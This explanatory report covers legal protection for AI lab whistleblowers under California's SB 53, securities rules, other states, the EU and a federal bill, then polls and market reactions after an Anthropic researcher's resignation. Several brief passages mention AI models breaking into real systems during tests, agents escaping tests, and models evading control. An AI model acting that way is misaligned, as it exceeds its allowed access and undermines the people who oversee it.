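California's general whistleblower law applies to every industry. Under *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (Justia, 2024), an employer may not stop employees from giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employer also may not retaliate against them for such reports. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, notes that the general law leaves out contractors and covers only reports of violations of law. A new employer may not punish someone for having reported a previous employer, but the law doesn't clearly cover retaliation by the company that person left.

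Workers use this law often. In 2022, California's supreme court decided a dispute over the standard of proof in a case against the paint maker PPG, which the California Workplace Law Blog covered. An employee has to show only that reporting contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. According to CalCPA's *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024), California now also presumes retaliation if an employer disciplines or dismisses someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, although the employer can rebut this by giving a legitimate reason.

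The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. The term covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about having followed it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

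A safety shortcut by one of the largest developers can now be illegal in California, and the general law protects any employee who reports one to the government. This partly addresses the warning by Bommasani and colleagues that a company could ignore its own protocol without breaking any law. But companies still write their own safety frameworks, and a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore still drop its tests of fine-tuned models, as it did in April 2025. In late January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer, though the number has probably grown as companies train larger models.

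SB 53 also protects some warnings about danger even when nobody has broken a law, but only if they come from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the phrase could include most people who work on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have been covered.

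A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve an AI model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, and neither would a cyberattack of any size that a person had told the model to carry out. Few employees could estimate such a risk with confidence.

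An employee who qualifies can recover legal fees and ask for a temporary injunction, for example to keep their job during the case. When deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The weak point is the state's fine for retaliation, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 per violation. That is a tiny amount for a company with $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more.

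#### What the late amendments removed

The whistleblower section was once the main part of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). In March 2025 the bill's official title was "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", and its digest did not yet feature a duty to publish safety frameworks. By September the title was "Artificial intelligence models: large developers". Winshell reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The enacted text leaves out contractors, who do much of AI companies' safety testing, and never mentions former employees.

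Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that these limits may discourage staff with reasonable concerns from speaking up. This is plausible, since employees have to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled on who is covered, but nobody has measured the effect.

No court appears to have ruled on SB 53's whistleblower section. Reports from covered employees are exempt from the state's public records law, so employees may be using the section without the public knowing. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about these reports every year.

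#### How SB 53 would apply to the dismissals at OpenAI

As safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Wang were probably covered employees under SB 53, which protects some disclosures to people with authority over the employee. Balesni says he discussed his proposal on readable reasoning with a board member and a senior executive. That discussion could be protected if he was describing a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but a general proposal about how to design models might not be specific enough.

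METR and Ryan Greenblatt are not on SB 53's list of recipients. If OpenAI fired Korbak only for how he communicated with them, the law would probably not help him, even though investigating the breach with METR was his job. LawAI notes that outside evaluators have no protection of their own.

### Securities law and the other states

The SEC complaint of July 2024 relied on SEC Rule 21F-17. Since 2011, the rule has forbidden anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It covers former employees, and the SEC has applied it to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that required employees to give up their right to a whistleblower reward. In January 2024 a J.P. Morgan subsidiary paid $18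 million over agreements with customers.

The SEC can therefore punish a company for a contract alone, without proof that it silenced anyone. But the report must concern securities law. A skipped safety test would qualify only if it meant the company had misled investors, for instance by telling them it tested every model before release. This will get easier to argue as AI companies sell shares to the public and publish more statements about their risks.

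New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that a threat of significant harm to one person is enough. The report must go to a supervisor or a public body, and the employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. The state's new law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, appears to have no whistleblower section, so AI lab employees in New York would depend on the general law.

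Illinois also has a frontier AI law, and in 2025 it separately extended its general Whistleblower Act to good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers. But most leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, and a researcher in San Francisco can't normally choose to have New York or Illinois law apply.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers the widest group of people. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and former workers, as well as colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation over a report. LawAI considers the protection of relatives important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and were then harmed at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for a different reason.

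The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act from August 2026. The act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Skipping a test could therefore itself breach the act, but a company might promise tests that the act doesn't require.

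The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an encrypted online channel in November 2025. People can submit reports and answer the office's questions there without giving their names. No enforcement case that began with such a report appears to be public.

Anyone in the world can send the office a message, but protection against retaliation comes from the national laws of EU countries. An engineer in Paris could rely on French law against her employer, but a former evaluator in San Francisco would have little chance of enforcing these protections against an American company.

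### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, with no threshold for revenue or computing power.

The bill protects reports on two subjects:

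- An *AI security vulnerability* is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. William Saunders's testimony about weak access controls at OpenAI would fit this well.
- An *AI violation* is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

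A whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct qualifies. They may report it to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, or people inside the company who could deal with the problem, but not to journalists.

Someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claimant would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into private arbitration first. The ban on retaliation extends to "post-employment" terms and to blacklisting, which are the main threats to someone who has already left. Reinstatement and back pay are less useful to a former employee, who would have to recover a loss on blocked shares as compensation.

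#### The attempt of September 2026

The bill has hardly moved through the normal process. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed in June 2026 that the latest action was still its referral to the Senate's health and labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it. Grassley could not schedule a vote there himself because he chairs a different committee, Judiciary. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups urged the health and labour chairman, Bill Cassidy, to back the bill.

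The Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. The Senate can pass a bill this way without a recorded vote, but a single objection stops it. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt failed. It isn't clear who objected. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's bill may have been one of them.

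In the other, better-documented case, Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill by his fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required an emergency off switch in advanced AI systems. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first.

Senators sometimes let whistleblower bills pass without objection. In May the Senate passed one by unanimous consent that would protect contractors from reprisals ordered by federal employees (Congressional Record, 2026). That bill mainly restrains the government, whereas Grassley's would put new duties on private companies.

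Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say this version added contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covered them. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill in November. If the amendment fails and the Senate doesn't act on Grassley's original bill by early January, that bill will lapse with the current Congress and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

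#### A federal law that could displace California's

A separate proposal could weaken SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft package, the Great American AI Act, that would override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the package's two authors, says the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. The package has its own whistleblower protections. Its authors have since split it into 11 bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which contains safety rules for the most powerful models.

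Federal law can override SB 53. If California could no longer require a developer to follow its own framework, an employee who reported a skipped test would no longer be reporting a breach of state law. To be protected, she would need an equivalent federal duty or a federal law that protected warnings about danger. In November, Lau and colleagues noted a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws.

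### The main laws compared

| Law | Former employees | What the report must concern | Who may receive it | Main remedy | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Protected from a new employer, otherwise unclear | A breach of law | Government, supervisors, internal investigators | Lawsuit, fine up to $10,000 | Frequent in other industries |
| SB 53, for covered employees | Not mentioned | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, internal investigators | Lawsuit, injunction, legal fees | No public ruling known |
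| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Covered | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC | Fines on the company | Many settlements, none known with an AI developer |
| New York's general law | Covered | A breach of law or a substantial danger | Supervisors, public bodies | Lawsuit, back pay, reinstatement | No AI safety case known |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Covered | A breach of the AI Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Set by each country | No public AI Act case known |
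| Federal AI bill | Covered | A breach of federal law, a security lapse or a substantial danger | Government, Congress, internal investigators | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation | Not law |

### A skipped test, reported in two ways

Suppose Nadia tested models for biological risks at a large developer in San Francisco. The company had promised in its framework to test a fine-tuned version of every model before release. Managers cancelled that test for one launch, but the company stated in its published safety report that it had followed the framework in full. Nadia has since left, with vested equity and a confidentiality agreement. She saw the cancellation but has no evidence that the model is dangerous.

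She first considers telling California's attorney general. Her information fits SB 53 closely because the company didn't follow its own framework and made a false statement about it. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Her own position is less secure. If the company learned of the report and barred her from its next share sale, she might not be able to rely on SB 53. The law forbids retaliation against a covered employee, and she was one when she saw the managers cancel the test, but she had left by the time she reported it. Her lawyer would argue that the law must include people in her position, because otherwise companies could wait to retaliate until critics left. The company would answer that the legislature wrote "employee" and could have added "former", as the sponsors of the federal bill did. No court appears to have settled this.

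California's law covers what Nadia knows but may not cover Nadia herself. The federal bill would, because it plainly covers former employees and penalties after employment. Her information may not qualify under the bill, though. A cancelled voluntary test breaks no federal law, so she would have to show a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond to a specific danger, and she knows only that nobody ran the test.

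SB 53 would not protect her if she had done the same work for an outside testing firm. The federal bill would protect her if she had been an independent contractor.

Nadia then considers telling a journalist. None of the American laws above would protect her. The company could sue her for breaking the confidentiality agreement, even if it had dropped its non-disparagement clause, as OpenAI did in May 2024. This may help explain why most of the detailed accounts of hurried testing at OpenAI came from anonymous sources.

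In an EU country, the directive would protect Nadia if she went public after reporting to the authorities and seeing no appropriate action, normally within three months. It would also protect her if she went straight to the public, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe that the public was in imminent danger or that the authorities would suppress her report. A test skipped several months ago would probably not count as an imminent danger, so she would have to report to the authorities first and give them time to act.

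### What developers promise their own staff

Companies can protect reports that the law doesn't, and several have published promises to do so. These promises differ mainly in which concerns they cover and whether they allow reports to people outside the company.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a possible breach of the framework through the company's policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate such reports. The company also runs an anonymous hotline, which it mentioned in its answer to the Right to Warn letter. It told Senator Grassley that staff may take concerns to any government agency.

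The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, or to the board if the report was about that executive. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that would discourage former staff from raising safety concerns in public. This second promise goes further than the American laws, none of which protects such public criticism.

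xAI's risk framework of August 2025 referred to employees' freedom to take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. A skipped test would seldom meet that standard. Microsoft's framework points to the company's general reporting channels, and Google relies on a code of conduct that forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of its policies.

None of these documents gives staff a general right to reveal confidential test results to a journalist, which the Right to Warn signatories had asked for as a last resort.

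SB 53 now requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and to send each reporter a monthly update on the investigation. Developers must also share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring in 2026 would have received a documented answer if they had used such a channel and OpenAI had run it as the law requires.

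SB 53 may also have made some company promises enforceable. If a large developer's safety framework bans retaliation, breaking the ban could count as breaking the framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The same promise in a staff handbook would carry no such penalty, which gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep it out of the framework. No court appears to have tested this reading of the law.

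### Did disclosures lead to these laws?

Several of the laws are too old for AI disclosures to have caused them. The SEC adopted its whistleblower rule in 2011, and the EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019. EU negotiators had settled the text of the AI Act, including its article on whistleblowers, before Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024.

The federal bill has the clearest connection to earlier disclosures. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) says the bill is needed because AI companies' "restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements" have a chilling effect on current and former employees. The public knew about such agreements mainly because of the leaks from OpenAI and the complaint to the SEC. Two of the bill's sponsors had already taken up the issue in 2024, when Brian Schatz signed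 the five senators' letter in July and Grassley asked OpenAI for its contracts in August.

The disclosures probably influenced the content of Grassley's bill as well as its timing, because its ban on contractual waivers and its references to former employees address the problem that the leaks exposed. Still, Grassley might have proposed something similar without the disclosures. He has promoted whistleblower laws since the 1980s, and the bill's procedure comes from a law for airline workers.

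The evidence that disclosures led to SB 53 is more mixed. The bill's findings describe whistleblower protection as a key instrument of transparency and cite the California Report by Bommasani and colleagues and testimony at legislative hearings, but they name no discloser. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced an earlier AI safety bill in February 2024, three months before the OpenAI contracts became public. Lawmakers expanded that bill over the following months and included protection for employees, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Disclosures may have helped sustain interest in protecting whistleblowers.

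That influence also had limits. The 2024 scandal was caused by a clause that forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI in public. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from going to the authorities or their superiors, so a company could apparently still use a non-disparagement clause that made exceptions for those reports. The federal bill has the same gap. Neither text would protect Kokotajlo for telling a newspaper about the Bing release, Coxon for posting on X, or Robinson for writing an essay. Legislators may have intended this, since they generally prefer employees to bring secrets to officials.

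The reason for Grassley's attempt in September 2026 is less clear. It came within weeks of Coxon's resignation and two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Kennedy also tried to pass the off-switch bill that September, which suggests that alarm about AI was general and that any one employee's disclosure contributed only a little to it.

### Objections to broader protection

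An AI company's secrets are valuable, and some are dangerous. A report about weak biological safeguards might contain test results that show how to get past them. Protecting only reports made to officials reduces much of this risk. SB 53 also keeps employees' reports out of public records and requires the attorney general to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing the reports on. The federal bill has fewer safeguards. It would allow a report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and some of their offices could protect a description of how to steal a model better than others. The bill's sponsors could require such details to go to an official with a security clearance without reducing anyone's protection from retaliation.

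Employers also have reason to complain about vague standards. The federal bill's definition of AI covers a lot of ordinary software, and the bill doesn't define what it means to respond "appropriately" to a danger. A manager who hears a warning, takes advice and decides to go ahead can't be sure whether that was a violation. Paul raised a similar complaint about the off-switch bill, asking whether it would cover software that doctors use to check prescriptions.

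Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have worked under the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. That answers the worry about the word "danger" better than the worry about "appropriately". SB 53 has exact thresholds, but LawAI expects them to deter employees because nobody can calculate whether a new kind of risk would kill 51 people or 49. If the aim is to hear about risks early, there is a good case for a vague standard, which leaves the employer unsure rather than the employee, because the employer has lawyers and holds the records.

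Another objection is that employees who expect to be dismissed for other reasons could file a safety report to protect themselves. Under the California standard, the employer would need clear and convincing evidence that the report made no difference. Honest companies could lose some cases, particularly if their managers keep poor notes. SB 53 lets employers discipline people for unrelated conduct even while an injunction is in force, and a reporter still has to show reasonable cause for the claim. Those limits should stop the most blatant abuses, but they would help less in a case like the OpenAI dismissals. The company said it dismissed the researchers over their handling of sensitive information, and at least two of them say the conversations in question were part of their safety work.

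## Polls, press attention and market data on reputation

A disclosure can hurt a developer that has broken no law, because people may stop trusting the company. Voters can press for stricter rules, customers can cancel, investors can sell their shares, and researchers can turn down a job or quit one. The public's reaction is the easiest to follow because pollsters often ask about AI, whereas the companies hold most of the data on customers, investors and researchers.

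Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best case to examine because it drew far more attention than earlier departures and several pollsters asked about AI within two weeks of it.

### The resignation and the polls that followed

- 8 September: Coxon announced his resignation on X in the evening, California time. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counts seven posts.
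- 9 September: His announcement had passed 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he gave an interview to Fox News. That same week Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, as The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) points out.
- 12 September: Dario Amodei published his essay in favour of pacing, and Sam Altman agreed. Amodei also said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".
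- 13–15 September: The firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the results. AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity according to 17%, while 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one. A pause in development had the support of 48%, and 31% wanted to carry on.
- 17–20 September: Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 US adults online. AI was having a negative impact on society in the view of 39%, up from 36% in August, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports. Slowing AI down would be a good thing, said 55%.
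- 1–5 October: Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) put favourable views of AI at 46% and unfavourable ones at 45%. A month earlier the figures had been 42% and 51%.

### Did the resignation make people more worried?

Pollsters can measure a change only by asking the same question before and after. Reuters and Ipsos did this and found a rise of three points. If their August sample was about as large as their September one, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to four points, so there may have been no rise. Navigator Research also repeated its question and found that respondents had become friendlier towards AI by early October.

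Comparing different polls is riskier, because small differences in wording greatly affect the answers. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought human extinction from AI likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Both polls came before the resignation. Comparing the 27% with the 63% in Politico's poll who saw at least a moderate risk could make it seem that Coxon had frightened the country, while comparing the 53% with the 37% who saw a significant risk or near-certainty could make it seem that the opposite had happened.

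Longer comparisons also point to party politics, because one resignation can't explain a gap between liberals and conservatives that opened over three years. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Even a clear jump in mid-September would have had several possible causes. The Politico and Reuters polls both began after Amodei's essay, and 69% of the Reuters respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. There had also been reports over the summer about AI agents escaping from tests. Some worries were growing before any of this. Gallup (2026) had found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025, and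 in August *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported rising concern among young adults.

Coxon may have helped to prompt Amodei's essay. If so, some of the concern that followed the essay was an indirect effect of the resignation. A survey already under way on 8 September would help to separate the resignation's direct effect from the essay's. Researchers could compare responses from 6 and 7 September with responses to the same questions from 10 and 11 September, before the essay appeared. Anthropic's fourth incident would still make the result harder to interpret.

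Politico also commissioned Public First to poll six countries later in September. More than half of adults in each saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, describes this as panic spreading from Silicon Valley to the West, but it gives no earlier figures for those countries, so people there may have been just as worried in the spring.

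### Attention to warnings and to specific claims

By 13 September Coxon's announcement had 169 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier departures. Jan Leike's post about OpenAI's safety culture drew 6.1 million views in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic drew about one million in 48 hours. The Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives a figure of 100 million people overnight, which is probably too high because one person can account for several views on X. Someone can also register a view just by scrolling past the post, so search volumes for his name would be a better measure of interest.

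Coxon was less senior than Leike, and his argument was not new, but Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. In February and March 2026, American opinion had turned against the data centres AI companies were building, and by September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who already disliked the industry were more willing to believe the worst about it.

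Lichtenberg's other explanation is an *availability cascade*, a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and each repetition makes the next more likely. A lucky early boost can start one. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or that Sharma's letter deserved less attention.

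Most of the specific claims have no comparable view counts because they appeared in newspaper investigations, not in posts on X. Politicians' responses are easier to compare. The Washington Post's report on the GPT-4o tests helped prompt the five senators' written questions to OpenAI in 2024. After Coxon's posts, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause development. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* also reports that the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction.

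In these cases the general warning reached far more people, but the specific claim gave officials something to request from OpenAI. A warning that makes the subject popular can also bring a new audience to older claims, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's about Bing. Joe Rogan, who hosts one of the most popular podcasts, interviewed Kokotajlo during the same wave of interest.

### Trust in the companies

Most polls ask about AI in general, so they can't show whether a disclosure hurt the company it was about. The polling firm co/efficient did ask about specific companies when it surveyed 1,566 registered voters for the consultancy Veleonis on 2–4 May 2026, before the September events. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that negative views of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI outnumbered positive ones by 20 to 42 points. Asked which of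 eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of respondents chose none or were unsure. Google came first among the companies, with 10%.

Veleonis sells advice on public opinion, which gives it a reason to make the industry's problem look serious. But if its figures are roughly right, Anthropic and OpenAI had little public trust to lose by September. Repeating the survey in October would have helped measure Coxon's effect by showing whether Anthropic's rating fell further than Google's.

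In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people tended not to expect the companies to manage AI responsibly by themselves. In May, the same pollsters had asked 2,064 adults why companies encourage people to use AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities said the companies wanted to gain power for themselves and replace workers.

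People who distrust AI companies do not necessarily support employees who inform on them. Someone may dislike OpenAI and still think an employee should keep to a confidentiality agreement she signed. To measure support for informants, a pollster would have to describe a case, such as a tester who tells a newspaper that her employer skipped a promised safety test, and ask whether the employer should be free to sue her. Respondents might well answer differently if she had told a regulator instead.

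### Customers, recruits and current staff

People who distrust AI still use it. Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 US adults by phone in March 2026, and The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* compares the results with those of April 2025. The share using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%. Only 21% trusted AI-generated information most of the time. In October, after Coxon's resignation, Navigator Research still found that more people used AI every week than viewed it favourably.

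These figures cover AI as a whole, so a customer who dropped ChatGPT for a rival's chatbot after reading about OpenAI would not change them. Revenue may not show the effect either, since a fast-growing company can lose some customers over a scandal and still report record sales. Comparing cancellations at Anthropic and Google in the weeks after 8 September would be a better test, but only the companies could supply those numbers.

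Recruits may care more about a company's reputation for safety. The Free Press Journal reports that Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because he thought Anthropic took safety more seriously. Leike had made the same move two years before. Wiblin thinks companies give way to criticism partly because they fear losing such people. His example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had promoted in private. After the draft leaked and critics attacked it online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part overriding state laws. But legislators and customers were watching too, so the example doesn't show that Anthropic was worried about losing staff. Comparing the share of job offers that candidates accept before and after a disclosure would give more direct evidence.

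Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly took his side. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, and the safety researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had largely escaped this kind of rebuke before, while OpenAI drew most of the criticism. But Hubinger's and Benton's posts are not clearly a sign of damage, because both still worked at Anthropic, and people who stay and argue may be more useful to the company than people who leave quietly.

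### How an event study measures a share-price reaction

Investors leave a better record than the other groups, at least when a company's shares trade on a stock exchange. Economists measure their reaction to news with an *event study*, which compares what a share did around the announcement with what it would normally have done. First they estimate the share's usual relation to the market from an earlier stretch of trading, often several months. Then they calculate an *abnormal return* for each day around the event:

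abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share price usually moves with the market, and α is its average daily change when the market is flat. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. On a day when the market falls 1%, the share price should fall 1.2%. If the share price falls 5% instead, the abnormal return is −3.8%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to react. They then average the totals over many companies.

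Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle-Blowing*, applied a simple version of this approach, subtracting the market's return from the share's, to companies whose employees had accused them of financial misconduct. Over five days around the announcement, the accused companies' shares did 2.8% worse than the market on average, and 7.3% worse when the employee alleged that managers had manipulated reported earnings. Compared with a control group that had faced no public accusation, the accused companies later had more restated accounts, more shareholder lawsuits, and weaker profits and share prices. The University of Georgia, where Call worked, says that the main findings rest on 81 companies and that share prices generally stayed weak for about two years.

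The number of companies matters because any single share moves a lot for unrelated reasons. If a typical share's abnormal return varies by about 2% a day, its five-day total varies by about 4.5%, so a fall of 2.8% would not be unusual. Averaging over 81 unrelated events cuts that variation to a ninth, or about 0.5%, and an average fall of 2.8% is well outside that range.

The two weak years are harder to interpret than the first five days, because employees may be more likely to speak out at companies that are already in trouble and would have done badly anyway. A control group helps only to the extent that researchers can match companies on their internal problems.

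A safety shortcut also affects a company's value less directly than false accounts do. Investors who learn that profits were invented know at once that their shares are worth less. A skipped safety test lowers a company's value only if it leads to an accident, a fine or lost customers. Some investors might even welcome it because it gets the product out sooner.

### Why AI developers' valuations reveal so little

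OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the cases of 2024 and 2025, so their valuations came from occasional funding rounds in which a few investors negotiated a price. Months of news separated these rounds, so nobody could isolate the effect of one resignation. Microsoft's listed shares are a poor substitute for OpenAI's because Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is only one part of a huge business.

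Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, and the price soon slipped from its first-day high (Wilcox, 2026). Coxon's posts two months earlier had not stopped the sale. They may have lowered the price, or raised it by making the technology sound powerful, but we can't measure the effect without a daily share price for September. Zarkesh's letter appeared in the same month as the listing, before the shares had traded long enough to establish a normal range of weekly movement. Even with years of data, an effect as small as the 2.8% that Bowen and colleagues found would be indistinguishable from ordinary price movements in a single company's shares.

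A reaction in a single company's market value is visible only if it is very large. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a personal scandal, according to Lau and colleagues. That figure is not adjusted for changes in the rest of the market, and the scandal had nothing to do with safety testing.

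SiliconANGLE quotes Azeem Azhar, an AI investor, who responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that if Anthropic was honest, the risk "better appear on their S-1", the document a company files before selling shares. The filing did warn of a catastrophic incident, but Anthropic's lawyers would probably have included such a warning anyway, since leaving out a known risk invites lawsuits.

### Publicists, rivals and motive

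Critics soon asked who had helped Coxon. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), published by the conservative site Townhall, points to an exclusive feature in The Wall Street Journal and notes that three AI safety advocates, including Kokotajlo, shared Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes. It also reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety groups and has invested in Anthropic.

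A more serious charge is that Coxon was dishonest about having outside help. On 9 September the Fox News host Bret Baier asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". He answered, "Not at all." Later that month the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY, a communications firm with clients in the AI safety movement, had sent an e-mail on 9 September trying to book him for an interview. Two people told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with him. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) calls his denial indefensible. Coxon told The Washington Post that no organisation had helped him promote the announcement before he posted it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread it.

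These statements are consistent if he hired the firm only after the posts spread and thought Baier was asking about the announcement itself. The e-mail is dated the day after the posts, so it can't show that DEY planned them. The date of his first contact with the firm would settle the matter. Neither he nor DEY responded to Pirate Wires' requests for comment.

His financial interests are mixed. Axios reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told the site that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could benefit if a competitor looked bad, but he accused OpenAI in the same posts. Wilcox argues in Blaze Media that warnings of catastrophe help Anthropic because they build support for rules that would burden its competitors, and he wants Coxon's publicity examined too. People who left OpenAI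 for a rival, as Leike did, face similar suspicions.

Even the critics mostly concede, as Townhall does, that none of this makes Coxon wrong. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the Pirate Wires report did not challenge his claims about AI. Companies also employ publicists, which does not by itself make their statements false.

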